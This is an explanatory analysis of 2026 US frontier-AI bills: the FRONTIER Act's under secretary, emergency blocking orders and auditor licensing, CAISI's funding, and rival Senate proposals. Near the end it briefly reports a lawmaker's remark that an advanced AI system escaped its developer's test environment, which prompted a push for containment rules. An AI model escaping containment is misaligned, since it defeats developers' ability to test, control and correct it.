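The FRONTIER Act creates its under secretary in one line of the definitions section. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the president appoints every other under secretary of commerce and the Senate confirms them. The commerce secretary alone would appoint this one. Senate confirmation would let senators question a nominee about ties to the industry, and might make a sudden removal more embarrassing than the one CAISI's director suffered in April. But it could also leave the post empty for months, and the under secretary's rules on safety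 plans, auditors and model changes would be due 180 days after the bill becomes law, even if no one has been appointed.

Companies may be more willing to show an unreleased model to testers who can't punish them, which is a reason to keep testing at NIST and put enforcement elsewhere.

The House Science Committee's bill goes further by forbidding any government body from using information a company gives CAISI to regulate that company's related activities. After June 12, developers would have good reason to want that protection. But if Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary might be unable to act on a danger that CAISI's testers had found. The under secretary would then have to learn about the model again from the company's reports or its auditor.

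CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million, the most a House rule allowed the committee. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money it authorises.

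The FRONTIER Act authorises no funding, although it requires much more work. The LessWrong critique predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", which seems right unless the sponsors add a budget. A regulator without staff would depend heavily on what companies and their auditors chose to tell it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days before having to make a fresh finding, with up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 under a final one. A company that defied a provisional order for its full term could owe $450 million for a single violation. But each order would have to state its basis and what the company must do to have it lifted. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. The rule that Commerce used in June did not guarantee Anthropic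 any of these protections.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is a venue rule as well as a safeguard, because it would keep the Pentagon, the NSA and the White House from using another law for the same purpose. BIS could perhaps still send a directive like the June one on the different ground that it was keeping technology from a foreign military.

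Compulsory testing can change little if the agency that does it has no power to issue orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's staffing. A company that released several models at once might get some of them out before testing was finished because there were too few testers.

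The July bill leaves much of the checking to private auditors, and companies would choose their own. Lerner and Tirole analysed a similar problem, in which a company picks the friendliest certifier that its audience will accept. Under the bill, any auditor licensed by the under secretary would be acceptable, so the most lenient one could set the standard for every company. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to prove their independence and by revoking an auditor's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent.

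The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow, but not require, the centre's director to publish evaluations, providing a legal basis for reports like those the administration halted in June. Two other provisions might help the centre more. One would entitle the director to join any White House process on AI policy, from which officials had excluded CAISI in May. The other would require the centre to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, after coordinating with the intelligence director, CISA and the White House science office. The president's June order relies on classified tests instead.

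The FRONTIER Act puts more of the duty to publish on companies, which would release their safety plans and redacted audit reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill drops the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. That could weaken the other reports, because often only an employee can tell that a company has left something out.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back under it.

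### Who gets to write the law

Members of Congress were also competing to write the bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that combined a power to block models with preemption and a legal duty of care for AI companies. Ten days later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, rather than the Commerce Department, enforce disclosure rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed the Energy Department as AI regulator in 2025, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

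In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The House proposal would give judges and juries a larger role in dealing with AI harms, which would not require a new agency.

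The proposed Senate select committee on AI would probably weaken the Commerce Committee's control over the subject, because a select committee can draw its members from several standing committees. Members of Congress who expect to lose in one committee have reason to want another, just as a company might want a friendlier agency. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), Zoë Baird, who advised the previous commerce secretary on technology, proposed a commission instead. Its members would include committee leaders, former officials, companies and outside experts. It would report within six months and could recommend a regulator but not create one.

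Over the summer Bullock told Transformer that change in this field tends to come in "punctuated equilibria", and that a frightening incident might suddenly make Congress want a stronger CAISI. Soon afterwards, when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July, Representative Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that same week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The escape is unlikely to explain the bill's emergency powers, which were probably already in the text. By late August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and have the committee take up the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

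*US HB9925* (2026), the bill tracker LegiScan's record of the FRONTIER Act, lists no action after the bill's referral to committee on July 23. None of the six proposals had become law by December 5. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
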